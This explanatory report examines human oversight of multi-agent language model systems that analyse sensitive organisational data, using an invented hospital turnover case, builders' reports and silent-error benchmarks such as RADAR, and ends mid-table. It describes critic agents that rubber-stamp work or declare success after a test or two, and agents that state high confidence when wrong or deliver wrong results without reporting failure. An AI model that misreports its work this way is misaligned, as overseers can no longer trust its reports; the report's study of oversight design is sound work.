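# Human oversight of multi-agent language model systems that analyse sensitive organisational data

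## How several agents analyse an organisation's data, and where people can check them

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another. Each agent is a language model that plans and takes steps towards a goal. Organisations use these systems to analyse records that few employees have time to read in full. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes several cases. At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' tax submissions, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. At PwC Singapore, three agents draft the research sections of internal reports. The recruitment company X0PA supplies agents that score and rank job applicants. In each case, a person must approve the result before it is used.

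The following example and all its figures are invented. A hospital group wants to know why its nurses are leaving. It gives five agents the question and access to exit interviews, sickness records and payroll. The planner turns the question into steps, the retriever fetches records, the analyst calculates, the critic checks the analyst's work, and the writer drafts a report. The hospital group hopes to get an insight, meaning a finding drawn from data and offered as a basis for a decision.

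### What an agent consists of

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives text containing its instructions, the task and any memory from earlier work. It replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text, which the model rereads before choosing the next step. According to IMDA, simpler language model applications also have a model, instructions and memory. Tools, planning and communication protocols allow an agent to carry out longer tasks. The system also includes controls on what the agent may do and a log of what it did.

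Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of agents that analyse data, write this process as a chain. The agent starts from a task and a body of data. At each step i it takes an action a_i, receives an observation o_i and leaves the data in a new state D_i, until it produces a result R:

(a_1, o_1, D_1), (a_2, o_2, D_2), …, (a_n, o_n, D_n), R

The observation contains only part of the data. For example, if the analyst merges two tables into one of 4,000 rows and prints the first five, the model's next step is based on those five rows and an assumption about the other 3,995. A manager who reads only R sees none of the 4,000 rows.

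### Why split the work

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives three situations that justify using more than one agent: material from one subtask crowds the text the model has to read for another, separate searches can run in parallel, or one agent has so many tools, often twenty or more, that it picks the wrong one. IMDA adds that a designer can set each agent's permissions separately, which may be the most important reason when the data includes staff records. The designer can then give payroll access to the retriever, which needs it, but not to the writer, which doesn't.

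Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill for a model's work) as a single agent on an equivalent task. Information also degrades each time one agent hands work to another. Anthropic therefore advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by type of activity. In one of its experiments, agents assigned to plan, implement, test and review used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. By October 2026, Anthropic was advising developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

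The hospital divides work among its five agents by role, contrary to this advice. Judged only on accuracy and cost, one well-equipped agent might serve the hospital better. Separate agents can have separate permissions, but this protects the data less than it seems to, because the retriever will pass payroll rows to the analyst anyway. The hospital does gain handoffs between agents, where a person can check what is being passed on.

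### Three arrangements

How many such places there are depends on the way the agents pass work around. IMDA distinguishes three simple patterns.

In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The hospital's planner passes a plan to the retriever, the retriever passes records to the analyst, and so on to the writer. A person can inspect the output at any of these handoffs. PwC's system works mainly this way, but loops back when the draft needs more material.

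In a supervisor arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, calls on the others as needed and combines their results. The hospital's planner could take this role. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) identifies the orchestrator as an information bottleneck, where critical details often get lost or summarised away after several handoffs. For example, the retriever might find a note that payroll codes changed in April. The analyst needs that note, but will get it only if the planner recognises its importance and passes it on. The arrangement does give a human reviewer one central record to read.

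In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand off to one another when necessary. For example, the retriever may still be collecting exit interviews while the analyst works on payroll, and the critic may send a doubtful figure straight back to the retriever. Anthropic describes a similar design in which all agents read from and write to a shared store. In that design, two agents may duplicate each other's work or keep answering each other's notes without making progress, so the designer has to set a rule for stopping. A swarm also has no obvious place for a checkpoint, where the system must wait for a person's approval, and the figures used in a draft may change while someone is reading it.

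Many systems mix these patterns. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 45 systems, shows a design in which a manager assigns tasks while the workers also message each other and share a memory.

### What makes the data sensitive

Sensitive organisational data means personal or confidential records that an organisation holds, such as health, staff, customer or case files. Much of it is obviously sensitive, such as a diagnosis or a named person's salary. Data protection law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion and union membership. The hospital's sickness records are in this category.

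Other facts become sensitive only in combination. The staffing file shows that three nurses left Ward 7 last year, which anyone on the ward would know. The sickness file contains no names, but it records that a Ward 7 nurse was absent for five months with depression. Once the analyst joins the two files, the report can state that one of the three nurses who left had been on long sick leave with depression, and colleagues who remember the absence will know which one.

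No agent needed a name to produce that sentence, and a person approving each file separately would have found nothing wrong. Hiding identities from the agents gives only limited protection. IMDA describes Terminal 3, a company whose payroll agent sees only opaque reference numbers while names, salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware. This keeps the agent from revealing a bank account, but it would not have helped on Ward 7, where the group is too small for reference numbers to hide anyone's identity.

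Using several agents also creates more places where such a combination can end up. IMDA notes that agents often share context, memory and intermediate outputs, which makes sensitive data more likely to reach a log or a less secure agent. These routes are all internal channels, so someone who checks only the final report won't see them.

### One question, six places to look

The nurse-turnover question passes through six steps, and a person could step in at any of them.

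| Step | What a person could check | What that person needs to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Whether "leaving" means what management meant, over which period, compared with whom | The plan in plain words, with its assumptions written out |
| Choice of sources | Whether each source is relevant, current and permitted for this purpose | A list with dates, coverage and access rights, including sources the agents passed over |
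| Retrieval | Whether the query fetched the right people and fields | The query, the row counts, a sample of rows and an independent headcount |
| Calculation | Whether the code does what the plan asked for | The code, the intermediate tables and one ward worked out by hand |
| Critique | What the critic tested and what it let through | Its criteria, its test results and the work it passed |
| Written insight | Whether each sentence follows from the evidence, and whether any group is too small to publish | The draft, with a link from every claim to its figure or interview |

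Each of these checks can miss errors. The question "Why are our nurses leaving?" does not specify whether retiring or moving to another ward counts as leaving. Zhou and colleagues call this the missing clarification problem. An analytical request often has several valid readings, each of which runs without an error but gives a different result, and current agents tend to choose the most likely reading without asking. A reviewer can correct a definition that appears in the plan, and IMDA suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. However, the reviewer will miss an assumption that the planner never wrote down, and even a good plan is not evidence that the other agents followed it.

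Outdated sources are fairly easy to spot in a list that gives their dates. Cyber Sierra, another company among IMDA's cases, found that its agent gave inaccurate answers when its document store held several versions of the same document, some expired. The company fixed this by recording versions and expiry dates. Gaps inside a source are harder to see, because a file of exit interviews still looks complete if the angriest nurses skipped theirs.

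Suppose an error enters at retrieval. The payroll database has one field for the end of a post and another for the end of employment, and the retriever picks the end of the post. Nurses who moved from one ward to another are then counted as leavers. Of 300 apparent leavers, 90 still work for the group. Zhou and colleagues warn that a query can run without errors and still select the wrong column, value or relationship. Checking a sample of rows won't reveal the mistake, because every row shows a real nurse with a real date. Someone who knows the payroll system might notice it, as might someone who compares the total with the personnel department's count. Inspecting the rows also exposes named colleagues' pay and sickness records to one more person.

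The analyst then finds that nurses on wards with many night shifts "leave" at twice the usual rate. The arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer who works out one ward by hand from the same rows will get the same number, because this check tests the calculation but not the input. Zhou and colleagues describe how an agent may be uncertain that a column matches a question, but that uncertainty does not carry through to the query, the join or the chart. The analyst receives a column of dates with no sign that the match was weak. This produces a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no warning.

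The critic agent should help here, but that depends on its instructions. According to Anthropic, a verifier with no criteria beyond "check whether this is good" will rubber-stamp the work. Anthropic also found that verifiers tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. A person can find both faults by reading the critic's criteria and test results. But even a thorough critic, if it receives only the analyst's code and table, will reproduce the figure and pass it, because it can't see that the field is wrong. A reviewer who checks only the critic's work will miss the error for the same reason.

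So the writer states, in fluent prose, that night work is driving nurses out of the hospital. A careful reader may object that the data show a pattern but don't establish a cause, or may strike out the line about Ward 7. But the reader can't tell from the text that 90 of the nurses counted as leavers still work at the hospital. To find that out, the reader would have to trace the figure back to the query.

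The companies in IMDA's cases nevertheless mostly place people at this last step. PwC's specialists refine and approve drafts, and X0PA's customers decide on shortlists and final selections. Bank of Singapore adds an earlier review, after the agents have assessed the income documents, so its staff can catch a misread figure before the agents use it in an argument. Rahman and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 45 research systems they surveyed had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. They also concluded that early errors can spread unnoticed into later results and that human checkpoints could make such systems considerably more reliable. Their survey covers work from 2023 to 2025, so it is a poor guide to what vendors sell now.

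### How a system that only reads can do harm

The hospital's agents read data and write a report, but they cannot change a rota, a salary or a personnel file. IMDA treats this distinction as a factor in risk, because an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. The report can still harm the people described in the data, because someone acts on it. The hospital responds to the report by moving its retention budget to a bonus for night shifts, and the wards where nurses really are resigning get nothing. A manager who reads on another page that nurses with long absences are more likely to leave may hesitate to promote one. Limiting the agents' access rights does not prevent either decision.

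In recruitment, fewer steps separate an agent's report from the person it affects. X0PA's agents only recommend candidates, and recruiters decide. The company trains recruiters to expect that an agent may misinterpret an unusual career path. If an agent ranks an applicant low for that reason, the applicant depends entirely on a recruiter to consider them despite the ranking.

### Four levels of human involvement

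How much a person takes part is a choice for the designer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes this its starting point: developers can run an agent with the same capabilities, in the same setting, at different levels of autonomy. The essay names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA cites it and sets out four levels, without the consultant. Applied to the hospital, they look like this:

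- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action. An analyst in the personnel department would approve each query before it ran.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. The personnel analyst would approve the plan and the sources, and could correct the payroll query halfway through.
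- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. The personnel analyst might see nothing until the final report.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent completes the task without approval, and someone may audit it later. The report would go straight to ward managers.

IMDA's examples of significant and critical steps are writing to a database, deleting one and making a payment. If the hospital copied these examples literally, agents that only read data could reach the third level and never have to stop. Similarly, Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, by default requires approval to edit a file but not to read one. That is reasonable for program code, but reading sickness records is itself sensitive. IMDA does list access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor, and it recommends approval for final decisions in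 fields such as healthcare. The hospital would have to turn this guidance into its own checkpoints, perhaps before the agents first join sickness records to payroll, before any table covers fewer than ten people, and before the report leaves the personnel department.

### Validation and oversight

Approval at a checkpoint is human validation, meaning a person's check of a particular plan, intermediate result or output. Human oversight is broader and covers all the ways people monitor, question, correct and stop a system. For example, the personnel analyst validates the turnover report by reading it and signing it off. Oversight includes the earlier decision to let the retriever read sickness records, an alert when the retriever queries a database outside its task, and a named person with the power to switch the system off. It also needs an audit trail, the record of which agent or person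 did what, with which data and when.

Someone also has to monitor the reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an agent's work and how long they take. Few rejections or very quick approvals may point to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when one's own check would have found it wrong. An organisation can therefore have a lot of validation but very little oversight. For example, if the personnel analyst approves forty reports in a row at two minutes each and nobody looks at those numbers, the 90 nurses who changed wards are still counted as leavers in the approved reports.

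## What builders report from working systems

Most of what outsiders know about working systems comes from the people who built them. Builders can reliably say which agents they set up, where the data is stored and where a person steps in. Their evidence that a system works is weaker, because they usually choose the tests, sometimes choose the judges, and seldom run the same task without the agents for comparison. The systems counted as working here also vary widely in how much they have been used. One has handled several hundred sessions for paying customers and three went through pilots with a client's staff, but others are prototypes that have run only on synthetic patients or old public emails.

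### Checking every output

In the simplest arrangement, agents write a draft and a person reads it. Renney, Nethercott and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at a British utilities company in *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems*. Most of them work for Kaze, the Bath consultancy that built it. Agents extract the details of a customer's email, look up help articles and the customer's record, and draft a reply from a template. A member of staff refines each draft before it goes out. The processing takes place in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

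Three participants rated the system's replies to 24 real customer emails. The average scores for correctness, usefulness, clarity, groundedness and safety were all above 3 out of 5. However, the participants' safety ratings ranged from 3.3 to 5.0, so the strictness of this checkpoint may depend on who reviews the draft. Nobody rated staff-written replies on the same scale, so the scores have no baseline. A draft costs about £0.05, compared with the company's estimate of £0.33 for a reply written by hand. The saving depends on how long staff spend refining the drafts, which Renney and colleagues do not report.

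Their other two clients wanted systems that answer questions. At a large telecommunications company, a coordinator agent takes a security analyst's question and passes it to an agent that searches threat reports, an agent that queries a database of known software flaws, or both. The system runs on the company's own premises. The evidence that it works is favourable feedback from the people who tried it.

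The remaining client is a national organisation whose sites had each recorded their assets differently. A coordinator agent passes questions to retrieval agents, which search the different datasets inside the client's Azure cloud. Ten senior staff used the system for a month and left comments. Software classified 61 per cent of the comments as positive by matching their words against lists of positive and negative terms. This measures how pleased the staff sounded, and staff can comment favourably on a wrong asset count if the system states it confidently.

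Renney and colleagues conclude from all three pilots that people still need to be involved. They may well be right, but the pilots didn't test this, because nobody counted the errors that people caught.

### Showing records instead of conclusions

An alternative is to stop the models from writing conclusions. *A Cloud-Native Architecture for Human-in-Control LLM-Assisted OpenSearch in Investigative Settings* (Puhani, Brehmer and Prieß, 2026) describes a search tool designed at the state police of Schleswig-Holstein in Germany. It is meant for searching witness statements, interview transcripts and messages in cases such as crimes against humanity.

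An investigator types a question in ordinary language. An agent called the Query Architect writes out its interpretation and turns it into a database query. A second agent, the Auditor, checks the query against a list of known mistakes, such as searching by similarity of meaning for a person's name when the index has a sender field. Ordinary search software then runs the query and returns the documents themselves. The models are given only the schema (the list of fields in the index), never the evidence. The design uses models hosted on local servers, so even the investigator's question stays inside the organisation.

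The models don't write about the evidence, so they can't invent any, and witness statements stay out of the messages between agents. The query can still miss a document, and an investigator can't tell from the results that it is missing. The tool displays the query beside the results so that the investigator can correct it. But Puhani and colleagues say they built the tool because most investigators don't know the query language, so the display will mainly help those who could have written the query themselves.

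The law restricts real case files to operational use, so the prototype runs on the published emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In early tests it produced valid queries, and the Auditor corrected basic errors. Puhani and colleagues plan to measure the share of all relevant documents that appears in the first 100 results, the most important measurement here, but have not yet done so.

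A hospital could search its exit interviews this way. But the turnover question also requires a count and a comparison between wards, which retrieval alone does not provide. Hiding the data from the models also has a drawback. An agent that sees only field names has to choose between "end of post" and "end of employment" without seeing the later salary payments that would show that a nurse had stayed.

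### Approving a method once

Nobody can carefully read thousands of outputs, so some builders ask people to approve the method instead. *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)* (Del Castillo Suero, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to grading the severity of patients' type 2 diabetes. Two agents search the web for clinical guidance, and a third reconciles their findings into a rubric with thresholds for four tiers (Baseline, Mild, Moderate and Critical). Three more agents then apply the rubric to each patient's record, with two assessing the patient independently and the last assigning the tier.

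Del Castillo Suero and colleagues recommend that experts choose or approve the sources, check the thresholds as the agents extract them, and resolve conflicts between guidelines themselves. A named clinician should then sign a numbered version of the rubric before anyone applies it to patients. They recommend checking early because a wrong threshold is hard to detect later.

The study did not test this procedure. The agents searched the open web, and the reconciling agent settled three conflicts between sources on its own. Of the three sources it used, one was a guideline for children and adolescents, and another came from Novo Nordisk, a company that sells diabetes drugs. An expert reviewing the sources might have questioned both.

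The results also show how much a signature on a rubric would leave open. The researchers turned the rubric into an ordinary program with fixed rules and ran it on the same 4,886 synthetic patients that the agents had graded. The program put 68.1 per cent of them in the Baseline tier, while the agents put 24.0 per cent there. To measure agreement patient by patient, the researchers used weighted kappa:

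κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the number of patients whom one method puts in tier i and the other in tier j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. Squaring the distance makes a two-tier gap count four times as much as a one-tier gap. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between the agents and the program was 0.428, so an expert who signed that rubric would have authorised two very different sets of grades.

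Del Castillo Suero and colleagues infer that the agents picked up clinical signals that fixed rules miss, but the agents may simply not have followed the rubric. The patients and their deaths were simulated, and the survival rates don't show which explanation is right. Of the 76 patients whom the program called Critical, 47 per cent survived five years. The agents called about 700 patients Critical, and 86.5 per cent of them survived, much the same as in the agents' Moderate tier. The agents did slightly better at the healthy end, where 95.9 per cent of their Baseline patients survived, against 92.9 per cent of the program's.

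Approving a method once controls the results only if the system then follows it. Comparing the agents with each other would not have revealed the problem, because the two assessors agreed almost perfectly (0.953). The agents used models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The study also ran a version with commercial models on 200 patients, and the two versions agreed fairly well (0.773), which matters to a hospital that is not allowed to send records to an outside company.

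Google Cloud's Agent Gym is an attempt to combine the reliability of fixed rules with the flexibility of models. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann et al., 2026) demonstrates it on invoices. When an expert spots an error, they describe it in plain language and an agent proposes a rule for recognising it. A program then checks that the rule matches the faulty case and runs it on a sample of other cases. If the rule matches any that it shouldn't, the program has the agent narrow it. Nothing takes effect until the expert approves. From then on, fixed conditions detect the error without a model. The repair may be a fixed edit, or a model may fill in particular fields or finish an analysis that stopped too early. The system keeps the original output alongside the corrected one.

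At the hospital, the personnel analyst could write such a rule after discovering the 90 nurses who had only changed wards: don't count someone as a leaver if they were paid a salary after their leaving date. Once approved, the rule would prevent the same error in every later report. But somebody has to find the error first, and the rule will become outdated if the payroll system changes. The current version doesn't track how well each rule performs or retire old ones. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report no accuracy results, so it is unknown how often the rules correct the right things.

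### Approving the plan and leaving the rest to critics

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system with more than 50 agents. They work for Isotopes AI, which sells the system. A planner writes the steps and the criteria for success, and nothing runs until the user has approved both. Other agents then write and run the code. From this point the system relies mostly on critic agents, which check the code, the charts and the final output against the criteria. Any critic can send the work back. If the critics keep rejecting it, or contradict each other, the system returns to the user.

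The code runs on the customer's data in a separate environment, and the models receive summaries of the results. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues write that data never reaches the models, but they also list "sample rows" among the things the agents receive. A sample row from payroll data would include a colleague's salary. Because the agents that write code and the critics use models from different companies, such a row could reach more than one company.

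Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that the system intercepts over 90 per cent of errors before users see them. They counted sessions, 522 in all. In 130 of these the critics passed the work at the first attempt. Of the other 392, the code critic resolved 337, the chart critic 7 and the output critic 7. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41. The overall figure is therefore

(130 + 337 + 7 + 7) / 522 = 481 / 522 = 92.1%

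Excluding the 130 clean sessions, which contained nothing to intercept as far as anyone knows, the figure is 351 out of 392, or 89.5 per cent. A bigger problem is that a session counts as a failure only if the user rejected the result, so a silent error that the user also missed counts as a success. It is also not known how many of the 351 repairs fixed real errors, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often critics rejected sound work. The code critic's total also includes syntax errors, many of which would have stopped the program anyway.

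The critics catch some silent errors. In a trial with nine invoices, the code critic noticed that invoice numbers, dates and amounts were missing and sent the work back until they appeared. Without it, the later steps would have run with those fields blank and produced a plausible result. The output critic, which checks whether the result matches what the user wanted, did much worse. It caught 7 of the 48 faulty sessions that reached it, and the 48 don't include sessions with errors that users also missed. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, the errors that got past every critic included correct work on a misunderstood request. The hospital's mix-up of two payroll fields was an error of this type.

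The builders also gave the invoice task to a single agent for comparison. It found the $40 discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, while the full system found it in 18 of 20. The single agent expressed high confidence every time, including when it was wrong. When the builders asked it to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. Most builders' reports lack a control like this, but it covers only one small task, and with so few trials the gap could be due to chance.

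### What each approval would catch

A person can also approve every stage. Rodis (2026), in *Towards automated data analysis*, did this with a single model, using records of 1.2 million Greek electricity accounts to estimate which customers might be stealing power. The model described the data and suggested methods, wrote code for each method, and then combined the results into a risk rating for each account. Rodis checked each stage before starting the next in a fresh session. The checks found code that ignored the graphics processor, a script that needed too much memory, and a summary with no rating for individual accounts. These faults are all easy to notice. The study offers no evidence that checking every stage catches less obvious errors, and it doesn't compare the results with an analysis done without the checks.

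No builder has compared these places for approval on the same task. The following table applies them to the hospital's 90 miscounted nurses.

| What the person approves | Example | Would it catch the 90 nurses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each finished output | The utilities replies of Renney and colleagues | Probably not, because the text gives no sign of which payroll field lies behind it |
| The records themselves | The police search tool of Puhani and colleagues | Only if the reader knows the payroll fields or has another headcount |
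| The method, once | The signed rubric that Del Castillo Suero and colleagues recommend | Yes, if the method names the right field and fixed code applies it |
| A correction rule, once | The invoice rules of Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues | Not the first time, but in later reports |
| The plan and its criteria | The financial analyses of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | Only if the plan says how to recognise a leaver |
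| Every stage | The electricity study of Rodis | Possibly at retrieval, but at the greatest cost in time |

Approving a method seems most worthwhile for a calculation the hospital repeats every month. The personnel analyst would spend an hour on the definition of a leaver instead of two minutes on each report. This approach suits the exit interviews less well, because no fixed rule can decide whether "I was tired of it all" is a complaint about night shifts. For the interviews, the hospital would need a model's judgement, and somebody would have to keep comparing samples of the model's output with the originals.

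An approval also has to apply only to what the person reviewed. If the payroll file changes after the analyst signs the plan, the approval no longer matches the data. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a frozen copy of the evidence and to the version of the policy then in force. The system checks the approval when it acts, and the agent never holds credentials that would let it skip that check. The experiments show that this can work but don't compare it with an approval process already in use.

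Some builders test their systems without a human user. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) describes agents that find shared datasets and negotiate the terms of use. In the test, a script answered the agents' questions. This kind of test can show that the software waits for an answer, but not whether a tired or hurried person would give a good one.

### One agent or several

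Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, has tested whether using several agents instead of one is worthwhile. The company runs automatic tests on its devices every night, and engineers search the logs to find out why a test failed. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a system that searches the logs and writes a report. One version uses a single agent, while the other has an orchestrator that directs four agents to fetch the test's details, identify the devices involved, analyse the logs and write the report. Both used the same model (GPT-5.4), data and report format, and ran in a cloud service that met the company's data protection requirements. Engineers use the report as a starting point and make the diagnosis themselves.

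Six practitioners at the company judged reports on two real failures. Their median ratings were higher for the single agent's report on every measure for one failure, and higher for the multi-agent report on every measure for the other. One participant said they would not have seen any difference if the reports had been shuffled. Jansson and colleagues also ran each version 30 times on each failure. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the multi-agent version took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. The single agent also reached the same conclusion more consistently, though this does not show that its conclusion was correct.

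An important weakness of the comparison is that Jansson and colleagues wrote the prompts for the single agent first and then adapted them for the multi-agent version. They warn that communication between the agents may not have been fully optimised, and that the multi-agent version is a controlled variant, not the best such a design can do. They also had not independently established the cause of either failure, so the ratings record only whether a report seemed right to the practitioners. They did not time engineers doing the same work by hand.

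*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from the Indian arm of the online retailer Rakuten. The platform's five agents answer business questions from sales and pricing data without a human checkpoint. The system passed 286 of 300 tests, while a single agent passed 218. But the single agent had one prompt combining all the duties and lacked the full system's filter for dangerous inputs. Without the 40 security tests, the full system still led by 246 to 197 out of 260.

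It is less clear that the number of agents caused this gap. When Manoj and colleagues removed either the agent that analyses the data or the one that writes the report, the quality ratings fell but accuracy stayed at 95.3 per cent. The gain in accuracy may come from giving the retrieval agent a short prompt of its own. In both companies, the version that performed better was also the one the builders had based their design on. A fair test would have different people tune each version with equal effort.

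Other builders' results suggest that the benefit of using several agents depends on the task. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares configurations on five software tasks with six models. Several agents improved average accuracy in finding security flaws, but one agent or none was enough for the other four tasks. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), several agents cost 2.02 times as much per question as one. Their answers were also a third longer, which may explain part of their higher quality scores. For the hospital, the strongest reason for using several agents was to give each one different access rights, but neither Westermo nor Rakuten measured whether that limits who sees what.

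The Westermo practitioners commented more on the contents of the reports than on the number of agents. They repeatedly named the log excerpts as one of the most valuable parts, because the excerpts gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also wanted direct links to the logs. They found the agents' explanations of their own reasoning unnatural and the stated confidence hard to interpret.

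The hospital could copy this by printing beside each figure the query, the name of the payroll field and a few rows with identities removed. A payroll clerk who saw "end of post" above a column of leaving dates might well stop to check. But the agents choose the excerpts, which limits their value. The practitioners worried that when a report calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there."

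## Benchmark tests of wrong analyses that give no warning

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues counted the errors that reached users of their financial analysis system, but they could count only those that users noticed. A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers, so its makers can also count the wrong results that a user would have accepted.

### How working code gives a wrong answer

A database reports an error when it can't carry out an instruction, for example because a column doesn't exist, but it gives no warning when a valid instruction doesn't fit the question. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of this from a benchmark of 210 business data tasks. In 100 of these tasks, an agent writes an open-ended analysis, and a language model marks it against a scheme that experts prepared.

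One task required the agent to select records by education requirement, using both a table column and the text of the job descriptions. The agent filtered the column but never planned the two steps that dealt with the descriptions. It analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so nearly a quarter were missing, and no later calculation could correct for that. The hospital's retriever would make the same mistake if it read the "reason for leaving" box on each exit interview and ignored what the nurse wrote underneath.

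In another task the agent's plan was sound but one formula was wrong. The agent had to compare sales channels, and it added up volumes and revenues correctly, but it used a simple average for the unit price where the marking scheme required a revenue-weighted one. It still earned five marks out of six, although its conclusions about which channels were profitable were misleading. Suppose the same kind of mistake were made with staff turnover in a hospital where one ward loses 5 of its 10 nurses and another loses 9 of its 90. A simple average of the two rates (50 and 10 per cent) gives a turnover of 30 per cent, which would look believable in a report even though the true figure is 14 per cent (14 nurses out of 100).

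Duplicate rows can cause similar errors. Lei and colleagues show a data pipeline in which one customer account appears twice as "current". The next step counts its spending twice, and the company's total comes out at 35,000 instead of 25,000.

A report can also mislead by what it omits. An agent that analysed data on students with suicidal thoughts got every statistic right but left out the statement of limitations and safety that the task required.

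Lei and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the best of them, GPT-5, earned about 44 per cent of the marks for accuracy. Newer models still make the same types of error in tests.

### How many failures look normal

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counted silent errors across three benchmarks with 1,054 tasks in total. KramaBench has 104 tasks in which an agent must find the right files in a large collection. DA-Code has 500 data science tasks, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data.

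The first system examined, DS-STAR, is an agent system with built-in verification that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results. Running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8 per cent), it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. These silent errors made up 38 per cent of all the tasks, despite the verification. The true share may be higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, and a partly wrong result may have earned some marks.

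Yan and colleagues then tested their own system, RADAR, which adds fixed software checks to the agent's work. With the same model, silent errors fell from 405 under DS-STAR to 289 under RADAR. The number of tasks on which the system delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR did not reduce silent errors by refusing to answer more often. Silent errors still made up 28.1 per cent of the results RADAR delivered, compared with 41.8 per cent for DS-STAR.

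The audit assigned each silent error to one of five categories. The hospital examples here are invented:

- Wrong scope or selection: the analyst counts bank staff as well as permanent nurses.
- Wrong transformation: a join between payroll and sickness records drops every nurse who was never ill.
- Wrong calculation: the analyst averages ward rates without weighting them.
- Wrong output: management wanted a rate for each ward and gets a single total.
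- Fabricated or unsupported data: the report contains a figure that comes from no file.

### A check that needs the complete list

In RADAR, the agent submits each operation in a fixed form that names the input tables and the settings. The software records what each operation returned and how much of the source the agent has seen. It compares each new operation with this record before running it.

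Suppose the hospital's analyst wants the turnover in intensive care and filters the payroll table for the ward name "Intensive Care", but the table lists the ward as "ICU". Without a check, the query would return no rows and lead to a report that no nurse had left intensive care. RADAR's rule for filter values would apply to this query.

1. An operation called Probe lists the values in the ward column. Suppose there are 14 different names.
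2. The software tests whether the list is complete. The condition is

   0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of different non-blank values in the column, L is the list from Probe, set(L) is L without repeats, and τ is the largest number of values the rule accepts. With d = 14 and, say, τ = 50, the list must have 14 entries, all different.
3. The list passes this test and does not include "Intensive Care", so the software rejects the query and returns the 14 names.
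4. The agent finds "ICU" among them and rewrites the query, which goes through the same checks.

If the agent had seen only a preview with three ward names, "Intensive Care" could still be in the column, so the software would let the query run. The same would happen if the hospital had 60 wards and the limit was 50. When a filtered query returns no rows, the software sends the agent information about the column's values. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides whether to accept it.

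Other rules reject a column name that appears in none of the tables, or a join that doesn't specify which rows belong together. In one task, an agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side. A rival system combined every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR stopped the join before it ran, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

### Why the wrong scope survives

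These checks work well on some types of error but barely reduce others. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4 per cent of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7 per cent with RADAR, and wrong outputs fell by nearly half. Wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent, or from about 171 tasks to about 161. It was the most common error with DS-STAR and makes up more than half of the errors that remain with RADAR.

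The likely reason is that the rules compare an operation with the data, while an error of scope is a mismatch between the operation and the question. Yan and colleagues leave the agent to judge whether the analysis answers the question. Suppose the hospital renamed its ICU "Critical Care" in April. The complete list of ward names contains both, so a filter for "ICU" passes the check, and the result omits everyone who left the ward after the change. Counting the 90 nurses who only moved wards as leavers would also pass, because "end of post" is a real column with real dates.

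This suggests that the hospital could let software catch missing join conditions and misspelt ward names. The personnel analyst's time would be better spent on who counts as a leaver, over what period, and which payroll field records departures.

### What the agent gets to see

To find out which parts of RADAR mattered, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time. All these runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

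| Version of RADAR | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | KramaBench score (%) | DA-Code score (%) | DABStep score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Without initial evidence from the files | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| Without checks, feedback and repairs | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |

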